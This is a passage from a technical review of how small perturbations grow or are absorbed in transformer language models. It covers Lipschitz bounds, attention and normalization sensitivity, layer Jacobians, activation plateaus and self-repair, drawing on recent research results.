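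They computed the local constant of individual attention layers in GPT-2 and BERT, another older language model, on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news stories. It grew roughly with the fourth root of the passage's length, so a text 16 times longer would double it, whereas the worst-case square-root rate would quadruple it. The exception was the pretrained version of GPT-2, whose constant could grow faster than the square root, apparently because its normalized vectors were longer in longer texts. They also obtained the square-root rate by building token vectors specifically to produce it, but they placed these vectors directly at the attention layer's input, and there may be no actual text that produces them.

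### How sensitive softmax is

In *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (first posted February 2026), Emadi measures the change in only the most-affected token instead of combining the changes across all tokens. In the example where n tokens attend to the same one, this difference stays at 1 regardless of text length. The resulting bound on attention has no length factor, so whether longer texts look riskier depends partly on the measure used.

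The paper's main result is an exact formula for softmax. Split the tokens into two groups whose total attention weights are as close to equal as possible, and let s be the total weight of one group. The sensitivity is

θ = 4s(1 − s)

At softmax's usual temperature of 1, if every score changes by at most a small amount δ, the absolute changes in the attention weights add up to at most θδ, and some set of score changes reaches that limit. Weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 can be split into two groups with equal totals, so θ = 1, the maximum. If one token has a weight of 0.9, the most even split is 0.9 and 0.1, which gives θ = 0.36. If one token has all the weight, θ = 0.

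Attention can therefore become quite concentrated without becoming less sensitive. Emadi followed three models with 774 million parameters through their first 2,000 training updates. The largest weight in a row of attention rose on average from 0.010 to 0.174, but the median θ was at least 0.995 in all three layers sampled (the first, middle and last). A minority of rows had one dominant token and much lower sensitivity. For a typical row, θ was almost the same at every sampled depth, so it would have been little help in identifying which layer would amplify a perturbation most. Emadi also made claims about how sensitivity scales with depth in earlier versions of the paper, but removed them after reviewers found an error.

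### Normalization and worst-case growth

Normalization keeps attention's Lipschitz constant finite, but its own constant is large. Layer normalization adds a small number ε to the variance before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. The divisor can be as small as √ε, so Emadi bounds the constant by the largest learned scale divided by √ε. With a scale of 1 and a common setting of ε = 0.00001, the bound is 316. The gain is at most about 1 for a vector whose standard deviation is 1, and approaches 316 only for vectors with nearly identical entries.

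The product bound must cover those rare vectors at every block. If each block has K = 1 after normalization, its factor is 1 + 316 = 317, and 24 such blocks give a bound of about 10⁶⁰.

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) showed in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that worst-case amplification can grow exponentially with depth, so a large bound is not necessarily the result of a crude calculation. They mainly studied batch normalization, which rescales each feature by its size across a batch of examples. Their networks have no nonlinear activation functions, and every weight matrix is a rotation or reflection with a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so checking only the weights would miss the growth. The overall size of the activations also stays the same after every layer.

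The proof uses two batches that differ by an exponentially small amount. In a small case with two examples of two features each, the first batch might contain (1, 2) and (2, 4), which are multiples of each other. In the second batch, one number is changed slightly, so the examples are no longer exact multiples. Rotating and rescaling the second batch layer after layer pulls its examples apart until they point in clearly different directions. The examples in the first batch remain multiples of each other throughout, so the two batches differ substantially at the output.

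Soleymani and colleagues built such networks and compared their specially constructed pair of nearby inputs with random nearby pairs. The gain for the constructed pair grew exponentially with depth, while the median and 95th percentile for the random pairs stayed nearly flat. Any valid bound for such a network has to cover the constructed pair, so no method of calculating it can bring it close to the typical gain.

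Images are approximately low-rank, meaning a few patterns of rows and columns account for most of their content. In a trained 56-layer image classifier, noise that introduced new patterns reduced accuracy much more than noise of equal energy that only rescaled the existing ones. This fits the theory, although the experiment measured accuracy and confidence, not growth from layer to layer.

The theorem applies less directly to deployed models. After training, batch normalization usually divides by stored averages instead of values from the current batch, so each normalization layer is a fixed linear function and the construction no longer works in the same way. Most language models use layer normalization or a close relative, which handles each token separately.

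### Testing whether a bound-based score ranks layers correctly

A score based on bounds could still be useful if it put the layers in roughly the right order. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (Baek, 2025; AISTATS 2026) tests this for rounding errors. It compares a 16-bit run of a model with a 32-bit run that uses the same weights and input. Computing with 16-bit numbers introduces small errors in every layer, and the mismatch is the relative distance between the two runs' final activations.

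The score for layer ℓ has the form

(estimated error arising in layer ℓ) × (1 + ρ) for every later layer

divided by the length of the final activation. Here ρ is the estimated constant of a residual block at the current input, so the second part is a local version of the product bound. The first part adds up terms for attention, layer normalization and everything else in the layer. Baek replaced the exact quantities with cheaper estimates, so the score is no longer a guarantee.

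The test used GPT-2 in 18 runs, covering two 16-bit formats, three text lengths and three random seeds. The sum of all layers' scores roughly predicted the total mismatch, with a mean correlation of 0.370. Without the (1 + ρ) factors, which account for amplification in later layers, the mean correlation was 0.206. Including them improved the prediction in 17 of the 18 runs.

To check the ranking of individual layers, Baek took the eight passages with the largest mismatch in each run. For each layer in turn, a 32-bit version replaced the 16-bit one, and the resulting fall in mismatch showed how much that layer mattered. The comparison with the score's ranking gave these averages:

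| Measure of agreement | Result | Expected from guessing among 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.362 | 0 |
| Pairs of layers in the right order | 64.3% | 50% |
| Most important layer identified | 26.4% | 8.3% |
| Overlap between the two top threes | 50.5% | 25% |

The score is clearly better than guessing, but it picks the wrong layer as the most important nearly three times out of four. The correlation also varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 0.156).

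Rounding may be an easier case than a changed input, because the score partly predicts where new errors arise, and an input perturbation creates no new errors inside the network. Without the part that predicts new errors, the score would contain only the (1 + ρ) factors. Each factor is at least 1, and earlier layers have more of them, so the score would rank the layers from first to last whatever the perturbation.

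Baek also used the score to decide which layers to stabilize during training. The method increases ε in layer normalization, which makes the division less sensitive to rounding. It selects high-scoring layers whose estimated error comes mostly from normalization. Two other methods had the same limit of 24 interventions. One chose layers at random, and the other used the score alone.

| How layers were chosen | Times a mismatch set in | Final mismatch | Worst mismatch |
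|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.67 | 0.001284 | 0.00849 |
| By score alone | 10.67 | 0.001221 | 0.00571 |
| By score and cause | 10.67 | 0.001243 | 0.00314 |

Averaged over three seeds, choosing by score alone lowered the final mismatch by only about 5% compared with random choice, but cut the worst mismatch by a third. Also requiring normalization to be the main cause lowered the worst mismatch by a further 45%. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing what was going wrong inside a layer, which a single Lipschitz constant does not show.

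## Jacobians and growth rates in trained language models

A Lipschitz constant gives only a layer's largest possible gain. The layer's Jacobian gives the gain in every direction, but only for very small changes around one input. Researchers can use Jacobians to calculate how much a small perturbation would grow through a trained language model, and the growth is often far less than the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants allows.

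### From one layer's Jacobian to a growth rate

If the input to a layer changes by a small amount δ, the output changes by about Jδ, where J is the layer's Jacobian, its matrix of derivatives. Llama 3.1 8B has a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so each layer's J has nearly 17 million entries at a single token. The singular values of J are the factors by which it scales small changes along 4,096 perpendicular input directions.

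By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a whole stack of layers is the product of the layers' own Jacobians:

J(total) = J(last) × … × J(2) × J(1)

Unlike a product of Lipschitz constants, this product takes direction into account.

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent converts a singular value of the total Jacobian into an average growth rate per layer. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, define it as

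χ = (1/T) ln s

where T is the number of layers and s is the singular value. A positive χ means growth and a negative one means shrinkage. The classical Lyapunov exponent is the limit of this quantity over infinitely many steps, which a network with a fixed number of layers does not have.

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, report the singular values of Llama 3.1 8B's Jacobian for the prompt "The capital of France is". The largest is 615.3, which over 32 layers is an exponent of 0.20 per layer, or an average gain of 1.22. The fiftieth largest is 31.1, an average gain of 1.11 per layer, and the smallest is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Depending on its direction, a small change can therefore be amplified hundreds of times or almost erased.

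A network's growth rate can be negative even when every layer can stretch some perturbations. In the earlier example, two layers each have a Lipschitz constant of 3 but together shrink every perturbation to 30% of its size. Each layer's largest exponent is ln 3 = 1.10, while the pair's exponent is ln(0.3)/2 = −0.60.

Researchers first worked out such growth rates for very wide networks with random weights. In 2016, Poole and colleagues found a transition between order, where two nearby inputs converge with depth, and chaos, where they separate. Inputs converge if the suitably scaled variance of the weights, multiplied by the average squared slope of the activation function, is below 1, and separate if it is above 1. Schoenholz and colleagues showed in the same year that signals travel furthest near the transition, so very deep networks of this kind train only there. Pennington and colleagues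 added in 2017 that training is faster still when all the singular values of the network's Jacobian are close to 1. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, mixed two activation functions in one network and got the best test results near the predicted transition. But the theory describes networks before training, and training changes the Jacobians of language models considerably.

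### Growth that the eigenvalues do not show

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the factor. Eigenvalues can be a misleading guide to amplification. Take the matrix

A = [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]]

Both of its eigenvalues are 0.5, which suggests that it halves everything. Yet it turns (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), a vector about ten times as long. Applying A repeatedly does shrink the vector in the end:

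| Times applied | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (10, 0.5) | 10.0 |
| 2 | (10, 0.25) | 10.0 |
| 3 | (7.5, 0.125) | 7.5 |
| 4 | (5, 0.0625) | 5.0 |
| 8 | (0.625, 0.004) | 0.6 |

A normal matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, and its largest gain equals the size of its largest eigenvalue. A is non-normal. Its largest gain is the larger of its singular values, 10.02 and 0.025, and can't be read from its eigenvalues. This matters for a transformer because eigenvalues describe the effect of applying the same matrix many times, whereas each layer is applied only once. A layer like A could enlarge a perturbation tenfold, and later layers might not shrink it again.

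### How layers change with depth in three language models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. For OLMo, they repeated the calculation at three points in training, including step 0, when the weights are still random. Comparing the later points with step 0 distinguishes the properties that come from training from those that come from the architecture.

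They describe each layer with two numbers. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, so a high value means the layer stretches some directions much more than others. Self-alignment compares the 64 directions a layer stretches most with the 64 directions it maps them to. It is 1 if the two sets span the same space, and about 0.016 in Llama if they are unrelated.

In Llama, the condition number is around a million in layers 0 to 4, drops to between 100 and 1,000 in layers 5 to 19, and climbs back to between 100,000 and a million in layers 20 to 31. Self-alignment rises with depth in all three trained models:

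| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

Early layers therefore change the direction of the changes they amplify most, while late layers tend to leave them pointing the same way. Fernando and Guitchounts call the early layers rotation-dominated, but they are not pure rotations, which would preserve every length and have a condition number of 1.

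The high self-alignment of the late layers comes from the residual connection. A layer's Jacobian is I + R, where the identity matrix I passes the incoming change along and R is the block's own response to it. Fernando and Guitchounts removed I and found that the self-alignment of R stayed below about 0.20 throughout Llama. But the size of R relative to the full Jacobian falls with depth, from 96% to 52%.

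OLMo's late layers were already close to symmetric before training. Training mainly changed the early and middle layers, which suggests that the network learns to redirect small perturbations there.

About 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which means the layer rotates as well as stretches. Large random matrices also have almost only complex eigenvalues, so this figure alone is weak evidence of anything learned.

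### Most of the amplification falls on a few directions

To follow a change from one layer to the end of the network, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians from that layer onward. They then calculated the effective rank of the product, which is roughly the number of directions that share in the amplification. If σ is a singular value and p is its square divided by the sum of all the squares, then

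effective rank = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Four equal singular values have an effective rank of 4. If one is 10 and the other three are 1, the effective rank is about 1.2.

In Llama, the effective rank falls from about 436 for the last layer alone to 6.7 for the whole network. The calculation kept at most 512 singular values, so the true figure for the last layer is probably higher and the fall steeper. Gemma's whole network has an effective rank of 5.9. In OLMo, training reduced the whole network's effective rank from about 326 to 42, a factor of about eight, or somewhat more if the limit of 512 also lowered the untrained figure. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the trained figure as two orders of magnitude below initialization, which matches a comparison with a single untrained layer, whose effective rank was about 4,006, rather than with the whole untrained network.

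They conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end. Effective rank doesn't quite show this. If seven directions had a gain of 1,000 and the other 4,089 had a gain of 1, the effective rank would be about 7, even though no perturbation would have shrunk. The safer conclusion is that a few directions receive most of the amplification. A perturbation with a component along one of them will grow much more than one of the same size with no component along any of them.

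### Removing non-normality

Non-normality turns out to be responsible for much of this concentration. Fernando and Guitchounts split each layer's Jacobian into a part that holds its eigenvalues and a part that holds its non-normality. In the small matrix A above, the first part is the two values of 0.5 and the second is the 10. They then multiplied the second part by a factor c, left the eigenvalues unchanged, and recalculated the effective rank of the whole network:

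| Model | Non-normality removed (c = 0) | As trained (c = 1) | Doubled (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Removing the non-normal part of the Jacobians raised the effective rank about sixfold in every trained model and made almost no difference in untrained OLMo. It also reduced the overall size of the product by several orders of magnitude, so this part accounts for much of the growth too. Replacing the non-normal part with random numbers of equal total size raised Llama's effective rank to 216, so its particular structure matters as well as its size. Still, an effective rank of 45 is small compared with 4,096 directions, so non-normality can't be the whole explanation in Llama or Gemma.

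Fernando and Guitchounts did this to matrices and did not run text through a language model without non-normality. As with the eigenvalues and self-alignment, the matrices were averages over the 1,000 passages, and an average can behave differently from every matrix that went into it. For example, a quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right both preserve the length of every vector, but their average is a matrix of zeros, which maps every vector to zero.

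Ostrow and colleagues studied the Jacobian lens, an interpretability tool from Anthropic that relies on averaged Jacobians. They found that the singular values of the average Jacobian differ visibly from those of individual Jacobians in four open language models. They also proved that averaging favours directions that grow strongly, affect later tokens in a similar way, and behave consistently across texts. A perturbation that grows only in an unusual context could therefore disappear from the average.

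Fernando and Guitchounts computed the exact Jacobians by feeding each layer only the last token's activation, so attention could not draw information from other tokens. Their results therefore describe how a change grows at one token, but not how attention spreads it through a text.

### Which parts of the residual stream a layer amplifies

A unit is one of the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream. Its gain is the length of the corresponding column of J, which measures how much the layer's output would change if only that number changed slightly.

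Fernando and Guitchounts asked whether a unit's gain depends on its connections to other units. They linked units whose activations rose and fell together over the 1,000 passages, then used an algorithm to sort the units into communities. Some units have nearly all their links inside one community, while boundary units have links to several. In each layer, they compared the gains of the 10% of units whose links were spread most widely across communities with those of the 10% whose links were spread least widely.

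In untrained OLMo, no layer showed a reliable difference in gain. Boundary units had higher gains in 14 of 32 layers after 471,000 training steps and in 24 after 1.41 million. In Llama, they had higher gains in 16 of 32 layers. In Gemma, they had higher gains in only 4 of 42 layers and lower gains in 13. Boundary units tend to have lower gains in layers where self-alignment is below about 0.1 and higher gains where it is above 0.5.

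The effect is too small to single out particular units for monitoring. In the median layer, the two groups differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation in OLMo and an eighth in Llama. The effect also depends on the algorithm used to find communities. The difference was reliable in only one of Llama's 32 layers with one alternative algorithm, and in 15 with another.

### Training makes layers more sensitive than the whole network

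Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, tracked growth rates through the training of two small models, Pythia-70M with 6 layers and Pythia-160M with 12. The measurements cover the residual stream of all 16 tokens in a prompt, so they include attention between tokens. Farid used power iteration to find the largest singular value of each layer and of the whole network, then averaged the results over eight prompts.

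For single layers, Farid subtracts the growth in the length of the activations, for the same reason that relative distance is often better than absolute distance. The last row of the table is coherence, which is the log of the whole network's largest gain, divided by the sum of the logs of the layers' largest gains. It would be 1 if every layer passed its most-stretched direction into the direction that the next layer stretches most.

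| Measure | Pythia-70M, untrained | Pythia-70M, trained | Pythia-160M, untrained | Pythia-160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean relative growth rate of a layer | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Growth rate of the whole network, per layer | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

After training, a typical layer of Pythia-70M could amplify some change about tenfold relative to the activations, up from twofold before training. The largest gain of the whole Pythia-160M network rose only from roughly 220 to roughly 1,050, while the product of its trained layers' largest gains is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. A product bound can therefore far exceed the true worst case, even when every factor is exact for the prompt.

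The directions that neighbouring layers stretch most do not line up, partly because two directions chosen at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. They would line up only if training made them do so, and nothing in the transformer's design requires this. Each block reads from a shared stream, so it can use the output of any earlier block and need not respond most to the one just before it.

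Fernando and Guitchounts's measurements fit this explanation. In Llama, the overlap between the directions one layer writes into most strongly and those the next layer stretches most was no greater than chance would predict. OLMo is a partial exception. With the residual connection removed, the overlap between its trained layers was nearly four times chance and peaked in layers 6 to 14, but it never exceeded 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

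The explanation doesn't account for why coherence fell during training. *MSign* (2026), which proposes a training method for preventing instability, instead reports that alignment between neighbouring layers tends to increase. It proves that the network's total gain must grow exponentially with depth if both the layers' gains and their alignment are large enough. The findings may differ because alignment changes differently in runs that are becoming unstable than in successful runs like Pythia's.

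### What attention, MLPs, normalization and residual connections do

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) break the growth down by component in *Chaos in reason*. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and they report similar results for the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini.

The largest singular value of the MLP block's Jacobian exceeded 1 in every layer. The average squared gain over all directions also exceeded 1 except in the first few layers, and both measures rose toward the end of the network. Jaca and colleagues predicted the average squared gain quite accurately from the size of the weights and how active the MLP's internal units were.

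A change in the input alters both the vectors that attention averages and the weights it gives them. Jaca and colleagues attribute all amplification that depends on the input to the change in weights, because with fixed weights an average cannot change more than the vector that changes most. This is correct for the most-affected token, but not for the combined change over all tokens. Attention's largest singular value was above 1 in every layer and rose roughly with the square root of the text's length, the rate that Castin and colleagues derived for the worst case.

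Jaca and colleagues describe normalization as counteracting the expansion in attention and the MLP. It removes the part of a small change that points along the activation, but it enlarges the rest if the activation's entries are small.

Most current language models normalize before each block. *Transforming Rank* (2026) shows that, in these models, normalization does not act on the copy of the perturbation that the residual connection carries. That copy keeps the part of the perturbation that normalization removes from the block's input.

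Whether the residual sum then grows or shrinks depends on the angle between the change already in the stream, δ, and the change that the block adds, Rδ:

‖δ + Rδ‖² = ‖δ‖² + ‖Rδ‖² + 2 δ·Rδ

If δ has length 1 and the block's gain is 0.5, the block adds a change of length 0.5. The sum of δ and this change has length 1.5 when they point the same way, 1.12 when they are at right angles, and 0.5 when they point in opposite directions.

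To see the combined effect, Jaca and colleagues slightly changed one token's embedding and followed the difference through the model. The difference grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle, and shrank in the last ones, even though the MLP blocks had their largest gains near the end. An operator who ranked the layers by MLP gain would have chosen the final layers, where this difference was shrinking.

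### Rounding errors in deeper networks

*Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (Tarawneh, 2026) studies how depth affects rounding errors, using random noise as a stand-in for them. The method adds noise to every weight matrix and every activation entering one, in proportion to its size. The amplification G is the change in the model's output probabilities divided by the noise level, as the noise level approaches zero.

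Independent errors add in squares, so G² is the sum of the contributions from every place where noise enters. If each layer contributes equally, G² grows in proportion to depth, and a network four times as deep has twice the amplification. This is much slower than the exponential growth that occurs when every layer multiplies the same difference by more than 1. A residual network scales each block's output by a factor s before adding it to the stream, and each contribution to G² also depends on s². Setting s to 1/√D in a network of D layers should therefore cancel the effect of depth.

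Simple fully connected networks followed these predictions fairly closely. G grew roughly with the square root of depth in plain networks, more slowly in residual networks with a fixed s, and not at all with s = 1/√D. But in most of the trained image classifiers, G stayed flat or fell slightly as depth increased.

In GPT-2, amplification fell from 7.3 in the 12-layer version to 3.4 in the 48-layer version. Halving the larger model's accuracy also took about twice as much noise (a noise level of 0.301, compared with 0.146). The 48-layer version is more than twice as wide, so depth may not be the cause, but the result shows that more layers don't always mean more amplification.

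Tarawneh also found that in the two smallest Pythia models, most of the change in the logits was an equal shift in all of them, which does not affect the probabilities. A researcher who measures amplification with a Jacobian of the logits would count this shift unless they removed it.

### How small a change has to be

A Jacobian describes infinitesimal changes around one input, so it applies to an actual perturbation only if the network responds almost linearly. Researchers can test this by varying the size of the perturbation. Jaca and colleagues found that the difference in the middle layers was proportional to the initial change raised to the power 0.993, very close to the power of 1 that a linear response would give.

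A similar test checks whether G is the same at every small noise level, as it should be if a network responds linearly. GPT-2 passed, but in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the two models in Farid's training experiment, G was 1.87 and 1.56 times as large with 0.2% noise as with 1% noise. Tarawneh's noise enters the weights as well as the activations, so this result doesn't invalidate Farid's growth rates, but those rates may hold only for extremely small changes to the input.

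An input change can also be too small to give a reliable measurement, because computers store activations with limited precision and rounding determines the result below a certain size. Islam and colleagues changed Llama's input by 0.1 along several directions and found that changes along directions with larger singular values generally grew more, as the Jacobian predicts. With a change of 10⁻¹⁰, the directions behaved almost alike, and even those with tiny singular values showed very large gains. Dividing the output difference by a tiny input change can therefore give a wrong estimate of the gain. One such estimate for the top direction was above 900, when the true value was 615. Averaging about 100 runs with slight added noise brought the estimate close to 600.

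Everyday perturbations are usually far from infinitesimal. A typo replaces one token's embedding with another and may also change the number of tokens, in which case there is no single small δ to multiply by J. If an edit keeps the tokens matched, a researcher can run both versions and compare the measured difference after each layer with the Jacobian's prediction.

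## How networks absorb small perturbations and where that stops

In the linear approximation given by a Jacobian, doubling a small perturbation doubles its effect. For larger perturbations in trained language models, the output often barely changes as an activation is pushed away from its clean value, then changes sharply once the activation has moved far enough. Researchers call the flat stretch an activation plateau. Because of these plateaus, how much a perturbation grows depends on its size as well as on the layers it passes through.

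### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

In early experiments, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran GPT-2 small on ten-token passages, changed the last token's activation near the start of the network, and ran the remaining layers. In one version, they rotated the activation while keeping its length fixed. They measured the effect with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

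The output hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When the rotation started from an artificial activation, a random vector with the same statistics as real ones, the output began to change immediately. In the study by David and colleagues, typos rotated the activation at the misspelt word by more than 40 degrees on average. The comparison is rough because that study used other models and a typo doesn't move the activation in a random direction, but it suggests that an ordinary typo can be large enough to move an activation off its plateau, the region where the output hardly changes.

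Heimersheim and Mendel were testing a theory about why networks might need plateaus. The theory is based on superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features (concepts such as "French" or "past tense") than its activations have dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, but that many directions can't all be perpendicular, so every active feature also produces small false readings for others.

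These errors can add up. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream typically overlap by about 0.036. Heimersheim and Mendel roughly estimate that 100 features are active at once. If each has strength 1, the false reading for an inactive feature is around 0.036 × √100 = 0.36. Later layers that compute with such readings would pass the errors on, so the network needs some form of error correction. A threshold would work. Subtracting 0.5 from each reading and replacing negative results with zero removes the false 0.36 but keeps half of a true reading of 1.

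According to the theory, plateaus occur because a random push spreads thinly over many features and stays below each one's threshold. The theory also predicts that a push along a single feature's direction leaves the plateau sooner.

### Which directions leave the plateau first

To test this prediction, Heimersheim and Mendel compared pushing an activation toward another real activation with pushing it toward a random one. Pushes toward real activations changed the output sooner, which seemed to support the theory.

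Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. Each direction was the target minus the original activation, so moving along it also removed part of the original. They instead used the difference between two unrelated activations as the direction and repeated the test on about 2 million tokens. The new directions had less effect on the output, and the gap between real and random activations almost disappeared. Heimersheim then added a note to the earlier report expressing less confidence in its result on directions. The finding of plateaus around real activations did not depend on this comparison.

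A 2026 follow-up compares each direction with mixtures of directions instead. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, built candidate feature directions from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They rotated early activations toward one direction, toward another, and toward blends of the two, and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the network crossed a threshold. They then fitted an exponent p to

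(a / a₁)ᵖ + (b / b₁)ᵖ = 1

where a and b are the amounts of the two directions in a blend at the threshold, and a₁ and b₁ are the amounts needed when each is used alone. If p is 2, the model has no special sensitivity to the pure directions. If p is above 2, a blend needs a larger push than a pure direction.

The median p was 2.30 for the concept directions in Gemma-2-9B and about 2 for random ones. Values above 2 also appeared in five other models. The effect is consistent but small. An even blend of two equally sensitive directions must go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as either one alone, which is only about 5% further when p is 2.3. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 and fell toward 2 as the test directions turned away from the true ones, so the effect may be stronger than measured if the candidate directions are imperfect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also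 accept that plateaus might reflect some other kind of learned robustness.

### Stable regions and how training sharpens them

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied what lies between two plateaus. They took the last token's activations after the first layer for two prompts, A and B respectively, and replaced the activation with the blend A + α(B − A), varying α from 0 to 1. They used OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

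As the activation moved from that of "The house at the end of the street was very" to that of the same sentence ending in "in" instead of "very", the smallest model's output stayed close to the first prompt's, jumped near the middle, and then stayed close to the second's. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the two activations are in separate stable regions with a sharp boundary between them. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost evenly, which they interpret as movement within one region. However, the curves show each step as a share of the total change, so an even curve doesn't by itself show that the total change was small.

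In a repeat of the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages, networks with random weights gave nearly straight curves, and the jump became steeper as training went on. It was also steeper in larger models, and the sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 7-billion one. More parameters and more training tokens both mean more compute, but the study did not vary compute separately. Two-dimensional maps of the activations suggest that boundaries sharpen during training and that some regions split.

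### Which components create the plateaus

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, found that the plateaus form gradually across the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large, with each layer making the flat parts flatter and the jump steeper. Early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than the same number of late layers.

They then blended the two activations while holding the output of one type of block constant. Holding the attention blocks constant changed the curve little, but holding the MLP blocks constant made the plateaus disappear. A version of the model without layer normalization had almost the same plateaus, so normalization isn't necessary for them. The overall size of the MLPs' Jacobians was low on the plateaus and spiked at the boundary. An MLP can therefore have a low gain for one activation and a high gain for another nearby.

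Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found a similar pattern in Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved an activation around a circle passing through two real activations and measured how far apart neighbouring points were several layers later. Points spread out little near each real activation but much more between the two, forming a barrier that was absent between pairs of artificial activations. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUC of 0.938 to 0.996, where AUC is the chance that a random real pair has a higher barrier than a random artificial one.

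Finlayson and colleagues call the low-expansion areas attracting basins. "Low" is relative to the surroundings, so a difference inside a basin could still grow.

Crossing a boundary can change the whole response. Pushing just the first token of Llama's answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into a basin associated with refusals made the model refuse to answer. Another experiment added a vector that makes Llama switch from English to Chinese, adjusting its strength for each token so that the activation landed in the Chinese basin. On web text, 6.6% of output tokens were then non-Chinese, compared with 8.2% at the best fixed strength. The improvement is small, but it shows that the basins help predict the effect of an intervention.

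### Gain measured with tiny noise

A plateau can make the gain at one size of perturbation a poor guide to the gain at another. Suppose the output follows an S-shaped curve as an activation moves from one stable region to the next, with the boundary halfway:

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5)))

Starting from x = 0, pushes of different sizes have these gains:

| Size of push | Change in output | Gain |
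|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0007 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A researcher who used a push of 0.01 would underestimate the gain at 0.7 by a factor of about 18. Trying several tiny pushes would not reveal the problem, because the curve is almost straight over a short enough distance and the responses would look proportional. The nearly linear response that Jaca and colleagues measured is therefore compatible with a plateau.

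Even the ranking of directions by their effect on the output can change with the size of the perturbation. Lee and Heimersheim tested the errors that sparse autoencoders make when they reconstruct an activation from a small number of features. For one type of autoencoder, perturbations along the error directions barely affected GPT-2's output up to a length of about 50, then changed it sharply. For comparison, the average distance between two real activations at the perturbed layer was 82. The effect of an autoencoder's sparsity on the result also reversed between short and long perturbations.

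Jacobians calculated at clean activations, such as Fernando and Guitchounts's, can also miss growth that begins only when a perturbation is large enough to reach a boundary. Testing perturbations of several sizes, up to the size of the actual one, would reveal this growth.

### Later layers offset what earlier layers add

A layer can cancel part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors added by neighbouring layers in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, the average cosine similarity between these vectors was typically between −0.15 and −0.3. If the two vectors are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the opposing part of the next layer's output changed with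 it. The pattern was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B and had begun to appear by 21% of the way through.

A gain measured right after one layer may therefore include a difference that the next layer partly removes. But plateaus can't depend on this correction, because GPT-2 has plateaus and is one of the two model families in which Patrawala and colleagues did not find the correction.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracks the effect of adding a vector to the residual stream. Over later layers, the cosine similarity between the perturbed and clean activations returned toward 1, and the component of their difference along the added vector decayed exponentially. The paper concludes that the network actively weakens perturbations. This is plausible, but neither measure proves it, because the similarity would also rise if the residual stream's norm grew while the difference stayed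 the same size, and the component along the added vector would also shrink if later layers rotated the difference in another direction.

### Self-repair after a component is damaged

Language models also compensate for ablation, in which researchers disable a component, usually by replacing its output with zeros, its average output, or its output on another prompt. Later components respond to the change, an effect called self-repair, so the damage is often smaller than the ablated component's own contribution would suggest.

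*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect with the total effect of ablating it. The direct effect is the amount the component's output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. The total effect is the change in that logit when later components are free to respond to the ablation. If an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3, or 60%, of the direct effect.

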